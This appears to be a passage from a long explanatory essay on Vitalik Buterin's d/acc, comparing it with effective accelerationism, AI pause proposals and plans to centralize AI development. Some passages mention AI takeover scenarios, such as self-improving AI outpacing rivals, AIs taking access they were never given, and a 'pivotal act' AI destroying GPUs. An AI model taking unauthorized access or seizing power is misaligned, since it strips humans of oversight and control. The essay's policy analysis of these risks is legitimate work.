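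This case is hard to place on Buterin's map. If one person had created thousands of fake accounts to vote the note down, almost everyone would call it an attack, and proofs of unique identity could help stop it. But real followers who vote as someone asks may believe they are correcting a bad note. The fake accounts are a problem for cyber defense and the sincere followers are a problem for info defense, even though their votes can look the same.

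X has added protections around the formula. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions that X searches for groups of accounts that rate notes together, and that it waits to gather more ratings before it settles a note's status. But delay can make notes less useful. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had seen complaints during the war in Gaza about notes that arrived a day late, when most readers had already made up their minds.

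### Bets and warnings

Prediction markets can respond faster. Suppose people are paying 60 cents for a contract that will pay $1 if an event happens. They are treating the event as about 60% likely. Someone who knows the true chance is 80% can expect to make 20 cents on each contract, and buying more pushes the price up. Buterin found a market on Sam Altman's future very useful during the OpenAI dispute, because it showed how much each new rumor mattered.

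Buterin admits that prediction markets are often flawed. Most have few traders, so their prices may contain little information, though he suggests that AI traders could help. Rich traders also have more influence than poor ones, so the markets are decentralized but not very democratic. By January 2025, he thought prediction markets had just had a breakout year as a source of information.

He has also suggested combining the two tools by having Community Notes give more weight to people whose early votes match the consensus two days later. That might make notes appear faster but could also encourage people to guess what others will think instead of judging for themselves.

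Warnings about scams fall between cyber defense and info defense. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, blocks websites on a list of known scams. Its rival Rabby warns you before you send money to an unfamiliar address, and shows you what a transaction would probably do. Buterin wants such protection to come with every wallet, and perhaps with every browser, because websites and applications may themselves profit from fooling you.

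People agree about most scams, but not all. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some Bitcoin supporters call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer. A browser that used their list of scams might block his website. Users who dislike one wallet's scam warnings can switch to another wallet, so nobody has to settle the argument for everyone. Building the warnings into browsers would protect far more people, but would also give a few browser makers much more influence over what counts as fraud.

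### A tool with no attacker

Pol.is fits the map even less well. People vote on short statements, and the software groups those who vote alike, then highlights statements that win support in every group. The mathematics resembles that of the newer Community Notes, but Wojcik and colleagues point out that their system places viewpoints on a continuous scale and doesn't have to divide people into groups.

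Buterin thinks similar tools could help the Ethereum community make decisions. A small group of developers can handle most technical changes, but he wants wider participation when a change affects the currency's economics or the community's basic values. He proposes improving Carbonvote, a poll that weighted votes by the coins people held, by also considering whether they had attended events or contributed to projects.

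These tools are useful, but Buterin expected this part of the program to draw the charge of "shoehorning". A town could use pol.is to choose the site of a new park, for example, which has nothing to do with defense. In 2025 he added a third dimension to the map, which runs from tools that help people survive to tools that help them thrive.

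## Where does it disagree with effective accelerationism?

D/acc and effective accelerationism (e/acc) disagree mainly over whether anyone should choose which technologies to build. Few effective accelerationists would object to better vaccines or safer phones, and Buterin calls d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc" that is more selective about what to build.

### From thermodynamics to markets

Guillaume Verdon, who runs the computer hardware company Extropic, introduced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. On 10 July 2022, he and a co-author known as bayeslord published the movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

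Jezos and bayeslord begin with the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into heat. Living things do this, and do more of it by reproducing, so the universe favors life that reproduces. Intelligence speeds up the process, because an animal that notices patterns can find new food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and markets give resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilization grow.

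The physics supports much less than this. Under the theorem they rely on, a process that produces an amount of entropy ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as the same process run backward, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This explains why eggs break but never reassemble, but it doesn't determine which of two different futures is more likely or how fast either will arrive. Graphite is more stable than diamond at everyday pressures, for example, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

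Even if the universe favored civilizations that use a lot of energy, people would need another reason to favor them. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem.

Their argument for variety is better, and it doesn't depend on the thermodynamics. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more. Suppose the companies in half of an economy grow by 20% a year and the rest don't grow. Average growth is 10% in the first year. The growing companies then make up 120/220 of the economy, so average growth in the second year is about 10.9%. If every company had grown by 10%, average growth would have stayed at 10%. But "fitness" here only means a tendency to grow, and a company that sells something addictive may grow quickly.

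Verdon and bayeslord use this argument against central control. They say regulators impose uniform rules, which reduce variety, and rely on crude models of a society too chaotic to predict. They add that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that if the person at the top is corrupt, the whole system fails.

Effective accelerationists also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether future minds are biological. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

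### The Manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, reached similar conclusions without appealing to physics. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, whom Verdon and bayeslord also credit. The machine is a loop in which inventions lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand pays for more inventions. Andreessen believes the loop will never end. Fortune (2023) remarked that he didn't mention hundreds of years of market crashes.

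Andreessen names both Verdon's and bayeslord's accounts among his "patron saints", but he is much more attached to human beings than they are. He says the machine works for us and that people will always be the masters of technology. E/acc is therefore hard to argue with as a single doctrine, because a reader of the *Notes* could accept that machines may replace people and call it progress, while the *Manifesto* rules out that replacement.

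Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Buterin agrees that delays kill people. They disagree about whether a delay could also save people, which depends on how dangerous AI is.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 20 million more deaths. Eight billion people are alive, so the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Andreessen never makes this comparison. He lists "existential risk" among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology, beside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and says many of the ideas behind the campaign come from Communism. Even if he is right about where the ideas came from, the danger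 could still be real.

### What they share

Buterin rejects the view that the best we can do is keep today's world "but with less greed and more public healthcare". Like Andreessen, he wants people to settle other planets. He thinks the evidence on slow drug approval supports e/acc, and he distrusts plans that depend on a few wise people at the top.

He also admires e/acc's appeal to engineers. He summarizes its message as "you're already a hero just the way you are", and understands why they prefer it to being told to stop. His own message is that they should build and make money, but take more care over what they build.

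Unchained concluded in 2023 that Buterin was closer to the accelerationists than to the effective altruists. That is a fair description of his views on growth and central control, but less so of his views on AI. Unchained said he had given "short shrift" to stories of destructive machines, but he had called extinction a big deal and explained how it could happen.

### Does steering need a steersman?

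In February 2026, Buterin was still arguing that technology needs direction as well as speed. He wrote that Ethereum and his view of advanced AI were about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration" (quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

An accelerationist can reply that somebody has to choose the direction of technology, and that whoever does will be the kind of central planner Buterin says he distrusts. Andreessen cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no central planner can collect it.

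Buterin partly answers this objection, since he doesn't think one person should steer. In his environmental examples, many separate groups moved in the same direction because they had come to care about the same problem. Balvi can pay for research on air filters without forbidding anyone to work on something else. If it is wrong about filters, it wastes only its own money. A dozen funds with different ideas about defense would add to the variety that Verdon and bayeslord value.

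Andreessen also favors some directions for technology over others. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, and he praises Richard Nixon's 1973 plan to build 1,000 nuclear power plants. That plan was a form of steering, because it set a target for how many plants the country should have.

The answer is much weaker on holding a technology back. Buterin says society should discourage technologies that favor attack, and he cites as a success the Montreal Protocol, which donors and public opinion couldn't have enforced alone. He would accept some government intervention, but the accelerationists' objection still stands here because the 2023 essay doesn't explain how people would keep such powers narrow once a government had them.

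### What profit misses

Buterin says the formula "maximize profit" won't lead to the right direction by itself. Andreessen thinks it works very well, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic".

The same number is a reason to worry. Suppose a vaccine would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $2 billion to the public. A company that keeps 2% of that value would take in $40 million, for a net loss of $60 million, so it wouldn't develop the vaccine, and the public would miss a net gain of $1.9 billion.

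This example only shows that markets produce too little technology. If every inventor kept 2% of the value they created, the most valuable of several projects that cost the same would still be the most profitable. When the shares differ, a less valuable project can be more profitable. The maker of a video game can charge every player, but clean indoor air is a public good, so a company that supplies it keeps a much smaller share. A harmful project can also be profitable when strangers bear the damage, as Londoners did with coal smoke. Buterin doesn't spell this out, though his examples fit it.

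Andreessen's position leaves some room for compromise. He thinks markets create the wealth that pays for everything else a society wants, including basic research, welfare programs and national defense. So he could accept public money for the research that markets neglect. His disagreement with Buterin is then narrower than the slogans suggest, and concerns how much research markets neglect and who should decide what to fund.

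### Is competition enough to keep AI safe?

In the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one of Verdon's defenders objects to the charge that e/acc would accept an AI that killed everyone. The defender says Verdon doesn't expect that to happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The real disagreement is over the "inherently aligning behavior of markets".

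The idea is presumably that a company whose AI cheats its customers will lose them to a company whose AI doesn't, and that if an AI tried to seize power, other AIs would have reasons to stop it. This is plausible while AI companies need human customers and workers. If machines eventually do most of the work and own most of the wealth, they could compete fiercely with each other and ignore what people want.

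The claim that competition is the safeguard also requires competition to last. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies. Buterin replies that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, and he fears that an AI able to improve itself would leave its rivals behind. He adds that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs could leave people as pets. His answer depends on a forecast of how fast AIs will improve themselves.

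Andreessen also argues that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. But workers can gain from trade and still earn too little to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the truck arrived, and most owners got rid of them because their work was no longer worth the cost of their food. Buterin doesn't address Andreessen's argument in the 2023 essay, where he worries more about people losing control than losing their jobs.

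He doesn't discuss the stranger claims in the *Notes* either. For example, Verdon and bayeslord say nobody needs to fear intelligent "zombies", machines that think but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and bacteria have thrived even though, as far as anyone knows, they aren't conscious.

They also compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes around the earth. Buterin comes close to replying to this in his closing pages. He values humans because they are the only beings we know of that sometimes try to work out what is good and change their behavior to match, as when people give up meat on principle. That reason would apply to any mind that behaved this way, whatever it was made of, and Buterin is open to people one day uploading their minds to computers. He and Verdon disagree less about whether minds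 should stay biological than about whether today's people get to make that change themselves or something else takes their place.

Another common reply is that nobody can test the claim that AI will cause extinction. Andreessen had already made this complaint in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Buterin's point that the arguments have survived years of scrutiny doesn't answer it, because an argument can survive scrutiny without being tested. He could have said that some steps in the argument are testable, such as whether AI systems take access they were never given, even though nobody can safely test the last one. The same complaint applies to Andreessen's own claim that the techno-capital machine will spiral upward forever, which he wants people to rely on even though no experiment could confirm it.

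### Whose weapons?

Buterin is "particularly ambivalent" about e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology. He says it was easy to see the good in American weapons in 2023, when Ukraine was using them to defend itself. But he thinks being enthusiastic about military technology in general requires believing that the country with the best technology will be on the right side of most conflicts for the foreseeable future. He asks whether an accelerationist has to be an "America maximalist" who bets everything on the country's future success and on the morals of all its future governments.

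The second bet is riskier than it may look. A weapon that stays in use for 40 years spans ten presidential terms. If each term had only a 5% chance of producing a government that would seriously misuse it, the chance of at least one such government would be about 40%.

Andreessen calls a technologically strong America "a force for good in a dangerous world", and warns that liberal democracies with weak technology will lose to dictatorships. This is a serious reply, because a country can't make its enemies stop developing weapons by stopping its own development. The 2023 essay doesn't fully answer it, since an army can still capture a town that has its own solar panels.

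But Andreessen's position is awkward too. He lists statism and central planning among his enemies, yet he is relaxed about giving the state the most powerful weapons in the world. According to Unchained, Buterin showed that accelerationists were making the mistake they saw in effective altruists, which is to rely on a small group to use great power well. Unchained also described him as "viscerally repulsed" by their enthusiasm, which is stronger than anything he wrote. The same argument has since arisen within d/acc's own camp, where some weapons investors now use the def/acc label.

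### The two camps since 2023

D/acc emerged after e/acc already had many offshoots. By September 2023, there were so many that one Twitter user joked about making people name ten, in a post that Studio Dirt reproduced. Technology executives had also begun to adopt the e/acc label, and 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the *Manifesto* as a formal statement of views that were already common among them. "Decel" is the movement's insult for people who want to slow technology down, so the headline harshly criticizes what the industry got for its political support.

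The movement still has some wealthy supporters. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduced an interview with Verdon by calling e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to people who spread distrust of technology. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted the October 2023 podcast episode in which he and Horowitz discussed the *Manifesto*. These examples don't show how many people hold e/acc's views or whether the movement has changed any government's policy.

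Buterin and Verdon debated each other on 25 March 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from a16z crypto, the same firm's cryptocurrency arm. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined them. They talked for more than an hour and a half, beginning with about 20 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization. They then spent about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that people run on their own machines, and only about eight on whether to slow AI down. They also discussed whether people can control acceleration at all and how humans might stay relevant as machines improve.

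The hosts summed up d/acc as the view that people should accelerate "but carefully, or risk losing control". This makes d/acc sound like a slower e/acc and leaves out defense, which Buterin uses to decide what to accelerate. a16z ran the debate again on its main podcast on 9 April, as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

Buterin moved further from e/acc later that year. On 9 November, Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin now backed slowing the race to build AI data centers. By the *Manifesto*'s reasoning, slowing it would be a decision to let people die.

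## Why does it not simply ask for a pause?

D/acc doesn't depend on a pause, although Buterin fears superintelligence and by November 2026 wanted a slower race to build data centers. He thinks people who hold back lose ground to people who cheat, rules about AI go out of date quickly, and governments would exempt their militaries. But he has also asked whether an outright ban might be more popular than milder rules, and in 2026 he moved closer to the people who want to slow down.

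### The case for stopping

The March 2023 letter argued that unelected technology executives should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilization. It called for a six-month pause that would cover every major laboratory and that outsiders could verify, and it asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and AI research in general could continue.

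A race can push everyone to move faster than they want. Suppose five companies each want to spend another year on safety, but each expects the other four to release their systems early. All five may then release early. An agreement that held all five back would give each company the year it wanted.

Campaigners have since asked for much more than six months. PauseAI, an activist group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an aggressive enough policy response could prevent the extinction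 they expect from superintelligence.

In 2021 Buterin gave one of these organizations, the Future of Life Institute, a large share of the Shiba Inu coins he had received. He made the gift two years before the letter, so it isn't evidence that he agreed with the demand for a pause.

Paul Christiano made a newer version of the case for a pause in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. He helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. The essayist Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. Christiano would pause progress on the algorithms behind the most capable AI until security and alignment are ready.

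Christiano expects stopping to be harder later, so *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents slowing down now as a way to make stopping possible. Suppose a laboratory trains a dangerously capable system and then holds it back for safety reasons. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system's files or the methods used to make it. The laboratory would then have given up its own use of the system without keeping it from anyone else.

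### What happens when somebody cheats?

Buterin's best-known objection to restraint, from the 2025 essay, is that whoever cheats will get ahead. A laboratory could call a training run a safety test, for example, or move the work to a subsidiary abroad. Its honest competitors would fall behind, and some would presumably start cheating too.

Buterin aimed this argument at people who want to slow technology or economic growth as a whole. A halt to one kind of AI is a much smaller demand, since a country could accept it and still grow richer from solar power, medicine and ordinary software. But the reward for cheating may be larger in AI than anywhere else, if the cheater ends up with the only superintelligence.

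The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, applies the argument to AI companies. Precautions such as closer monitoring require time and money, and he thinks a company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause would not be worth it even if nobody cheated. The start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, although he says his views are independent of it.

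Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks such critics attack a weak version of the unilateral pause. In his version, a company stops training its most advanced systems but starts again if nobody follows. It moves its researchers to alignment and to products instead of firing them. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than first getting every company to agree on a definition.

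Making a pause conditional changes what a competitor can gain from it. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and both work at the same speed. If A stops for good, B catches up after six months and then takes the lead, so B has little reason to stop. If A stops for two months and says it will resume unless B stops too, B must choose between a joint halt and a race in which A is still about four months ahead. B might well prefer the halt if it is also afraid of what they are building.

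This works only if A can tell whether B has stopped. Irving admits that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing. He makes the point about companies that promise to pause if others do, but a company deciding whether to end its own pause would have the same difficulty. Letting each company write its own definition makes a pause easier to start, but it probably also makes cheating harder to detect.

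The record on nuclear weapons supports both sides. Buterin counts non-proliferation as a success "so far." In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. One of the nine is North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, cheated on it, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has worked as well as it has partly because making bomb material takes large, specialized plants that inspectors can look for. Training the most powerful AI systems also takes large buildings full of specialized chips, so many pause advocates think governments could police a halt in a similar way.

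Buterin concludes that slowing down "cannot work forever," and most pause advocates could accept that. They want enough time for safety research to catch up. If that takes ten years, an agreement that collapses after thirty will have lasted long enough. His argument is much stronger against a permanent halt, or against a pause whose supporters can't say what would end it.

Some of them argue that the alternatives to a pause are unstable too. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz examines proposals for building superintelligence without handing control to it, and finds each either worse than a handover or "severely unstable." Refusing to build it is the only plan he knows of that avoids both problems. If he is right, a pause could be unstable and still be more stable than the alternatives.

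### Rules that go out of date

In the 2025 essay, Buterin also makes a more practical objection, using SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, as his example. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and altered versions of existing models if the alteration cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to test such models for safety before release, and the courts could have held them liable for taking too little care.

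Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called the bill a threat to open source, because its thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, Meta's leading open-weights model at the time, was probably exempt. His own complaint was that the bill was "overfitted" to the AI of that moment. In machine learning, a model is overfitted if it matches its training examples too closely and then does badly on new ones.

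New models soon gave him evidence. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that he considered state of the art, reportedly cost only $6 million to train, or 6% of the threshold. That figure leaves out experiments before the final training run, so it understates what DeepSeek spent. But SB-1047 counted only the cost of the computing used in training, so most of DeepSeek's other spending wouldn't have counted anyway. OpenAI's o1 revealed another gap, because it does much more of its computing while it answers a question, and a limit on training costs doesn't count that.

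Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly for a similar reason. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Pause advocates can answer that legislators should replace a badly chosen number with a better one. SB-1047 would have partly allowed this by letting a state agency revise a separate threshold for computing power from 2027, although the $100 million threshold would have stayed. Legislators could also base rules on what a model can do, whatever it cost. This is sensible, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, when it is too late to pause.

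A cap on computing power would also need repeated tightening. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that needs 32 times the cap today would fit within it in five years. Christiano's proposal to pause work on algorithms would address this problem but would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a data center more easily than they can detect research on algorithms.

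### Who would stop the armies?

Buterin thinks that if a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, soldiers will most likely be responsible. He argues that armies are willing to do frightening things and that they make mistakes. In early 2025 he could already point to the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. Yet a government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. The law would then apply to a university laboratory but not to the most dangerous projects.

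He cites the last half-century of biosecurity as evidence. A good example from that period is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built an enormous program to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. This is worse than an exemption, because the ban applied to the Soviet army, which ignored it.

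Treaties have sometimes restrained governments better than national laws have. Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention let inspectors watch them destroy their declared stockpiles, and they finished in 2023. PauseAI wants a treaty partly because it would bind governments themselves. But inspectors would need access to military sites, and no major power has offered that for AI.

Events since 2025 have also made Buterin's premise less certain. The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models, with no army involved. If companies are most likely to build the first superintelligence, a law that exempted armies would still cover much of the danger. The exemption would matter more later, when armies could adopt the companies' methods.

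Buterin wrote that these objections were no reason "to throw up our hands and do nothing." He used them to design rules with fewer loopholes, including a standing ability to cut the world's computing power for a year or two.

### Would people prefer a ban?

In 2023 Buterin had already considered something stricter than a six-month pause. Most people who answered his online polls said they would rather delay advanced AI than let one group monopolize it. He thought this helped explain why there was so much resistance to the licensing plans governments were discussing, which would let a few approved companies build the most powerful systems. He wondered whether agreements to ban extremely advanced AI research outright might "paradoxically" be more popular.

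The ban he sketched might exempt AI in medicine, and it would require developers to open-source every permitted model. This requirement would reduce the profit in AI, and so the incentive to race, while giving more people access to the systems that remained legal.

A ban fits d/acc better than it may seem to, because it treats everyone alike, whereas a license gives its holder power that others lack. But Buterin only raised the idea as a question, and later in the same essay he gave a reason to doubt it would work. He wrote that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless there is a world government powerful enough to find every small group experimenting on its own computers. A ban that stopped all of these groups might require the kind of central power that d/acc aims to avoid.

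Pause advocates could reply that this problem would arise only later, because inspectors can leave small groups alone as long as the most dangerous systems need huge data centers. The problem would get worse as computers improved, so the ban would mostly buy time, which d/acc could use in many ways.

Buterin also thought "pause AI" was a poor slogan unless someone added what people should do instead, and in 2023 there was little money in alignment research. This objection is about persuasion, so it could be right even if a pause would be good for the world. Irving's plan partly addresses it, because the researchers would keep their jobs and work on safety or on products that use existing models.

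### The calls to slow down in 2026

By late 2026, calls to slow down were also coming from inside the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), it mainly argues that people must deliberately slow the improvement of the most capable AI. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that a second part listed five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Amodei was asking for less than a pause, because a company that paces itself still trains more powerful systems. Buterin's argument about cheating also applies to pacing, because a company that ignores the agreed speed gets ahead.

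Some politicians wanted to go further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Geoffrey Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

Buterin was making narrower arguments for restraint. In October he praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* quotes him as saying that the world needs as much time as possible to check old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. He added that restricting uses is much less bad than restricting users. Moonshot's decision avoids his objection to licenses because it slows one dangerous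 ability and leaves the rest of the model available to everyone. But the decision is voluntary, and Moonshot could reverse it.

In *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, Dobler (2026) summarizes Buterin's keynote at Devcon 8 in Mumbai on 3 November as saying that a brake on AI is hopeless. This is weak evidence of what Buterin said, because the summary is one line of German and "hopeless" is Dobler's word. Faridi describes a keynote about security, in which Buterin argued that AI is undermining old assumptions, such as the belief that most software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws.

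It also fits badly with what Buterin wrote five days later. On the day of the keynote, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 28 of which would limit construction if passed. Buterin objected to the "strong emotional reaction" against this movement. Coinspeaker's Daniel Frances reports that Buterin made his case without relying on any prediction of doom.

- **The delay would be short.** Because algorithms keep improving, he expected existing data centers to do within four years what larger ones could do in two.
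- **The time would be useful.** People need it to protect the world against cyberattacks and biological risks.
- **Science would lose little.** Many things besides AI hold research back, so a one-year delay in AI would delay other research by much less than a year.

He concluded that a slowdown in the growth of computing "seems quite net good."

Better algorithms had been part of his case against SB-1047, because they let developers stay under a fixed threshold. Now he used them to argue that a limit would do little harm. The two arguments are consistent, but together they imply that limits on data centers can't delay dangerous AI for long either. His third point is a bigger change. In 2023 he had warned that slowing even one sector was risky because all sectors are closely connected, but three years later he thought AI was fairly loosely connected to the rest of science.

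Perhaps he thinks a worldwide halt is hopeless but a slower build-out is possible and useful. A town can refuse a data center without waiting for a treaty, and even if the company builds elsewhere, finding another site takes time.

### Stopping alone

The next argument was about what to do if no general pause comes. Some campaigners tell people at AI companies to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness," or SURA. As Buterin describes it, employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Scott Alexander argued against this and prefers what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, stop near the point of real danger, and use their lead to work on making their AI safe.

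In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, but he also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Buterin replied to Alexander on 28 November, saying he had only "medium confidence in all of this." He could understand why somebody who expects superintelligence within three years would be horrified that others who share that belief are building it at full speed. Pause advocates feel similarly, but his reply didn't depend on the case for a pause. He objected that Plan C relies on the leading companies being the good guys, and that their competitors could believe they are the good guys too.

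## Why does it distrust a single authority or a single leading laboratory?

Plan C is the latest of several proposals to make AI safe by putting one group in charge, or far ahead of everyone else. Buterin has argued against this approach since 2023. He thinks that the group in charge can itself cause the danger, that people don't agree on whom to trust with so much power, and that a tyrant with that power might never lose it.

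### Plans to put one group in charge

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would forbid anyone outside the consortium to develop advanced AI, though others could still build narrow systems, such as a program that only reads X-rays. The consortium would work in secret, put safety first and share the benefits among its members. The ban would end the race, but the three left open whether governments would agree to it. Buterin thinks a consortium that succeeded would naturally turn into a minimal world government.

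The ban would be hard to enforce. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that the United States, China and other powers wouldn't trust each other enough to stop, and that nobody could force a large country to comply. An effective ban would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing around the world. The argument is about a pause, but MAGIC needs much the same ban, with an exception for itself.

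Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that changes the world so much that the danger doesn't return. Such an act wouldn't need a treaty. His best-known example, from a 2022 essay, is an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI, so that nobody can build a second, more dangerous system. He said he wouldn't choose this act and used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. As Buterin describes the idea, people would still be in charge afterward, in a world where defense was easier. D/acc also aims for such a world, but a pivotal act would let one group impose it on everyone at once. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that a laboratory planning such an act would frighten all the others and make the race worse.

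Licensing is much milder. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of ability and be able to withdraw licenses. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. Licensing favors large companies, though it doesn't create a monopoly. If meeting the conditions cost $20 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would need twice that amount.

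Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper, is the most general argument for central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. People can't uninvent a technology once they discover it. If there is a black ball, Bostrom thinks civilization may need extremely effective policing and much stronger global government to survive.

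Bostrom's "freedom tag", the wearable recorder that Buterin cites as a warning, illustrates how far the policing might go. Software would look for signs that somebody was making a forbidden weapon, and officers would check the suspicious cases and decide what to do. Bostrom presents the tag as a thought experiment with a deliberately Orwellian name, and he warns that the same powers could make a despotic government harder to remove.

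Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race to superintelligence. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI until it fired him in the spring of 2024, and that June he published a long series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that a two-year lead over China would let the United States spend six months on safety at a critical moment, while a two-month lead would not. Once the United States was clearly winning, he proposed, it and its allies would offer other countries a share of the benefits and a promise not to attack them if those countries gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses.

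This offer is weak because nobody could enforce the promise. A country that had given up its own project would depend on the goodwill of every later American government. Buterin makes a related point about the nineteenth century, when people outside Europe learned what it meant to face industrialized opponents without being industrialized themselves.

### When the center is the source of danger

In the 2025 essay, Buterin supports this part of his case with three examples from the Covid pandemic.

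The first is the disputed possibility that government-funded research started the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of this research was "gain-of-function" work, which gives a virus new abilities, such as infecting human cells more easily. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies are divided. In January 2025 the CIA favored a laboratory origin, but with low confidence.

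A better documented case is the last known death from smallpox. Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died in 1978, after a centrally coordinated campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) had eliminated the disease in the wild by 1977. The official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from a laboratory in her building, one of the few that still kept it.

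Buterin's second example is the WHO's failure to recognize that Covid is airborne. It announced in March 2020 that Covid wasn't airborne, and didn't plainly use the word "airborne" on its website until December 2021. When so many people rely on one body, its mistakes spread widely. But online enthusiasts made mistakes too. They recommended the drug ivermectin to each other, and many kept doing so after large trials had found no benefit.

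His third example is that compulsory social distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that may last for decades. There was certainly a backlash, but it is hard to separate from anger about the pandemic in general. Compulsion also had benefits. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared six countries that required people to show a Covid certificate in places such as restaurants, and found that vaccination increased in four of them, including France and Italy.

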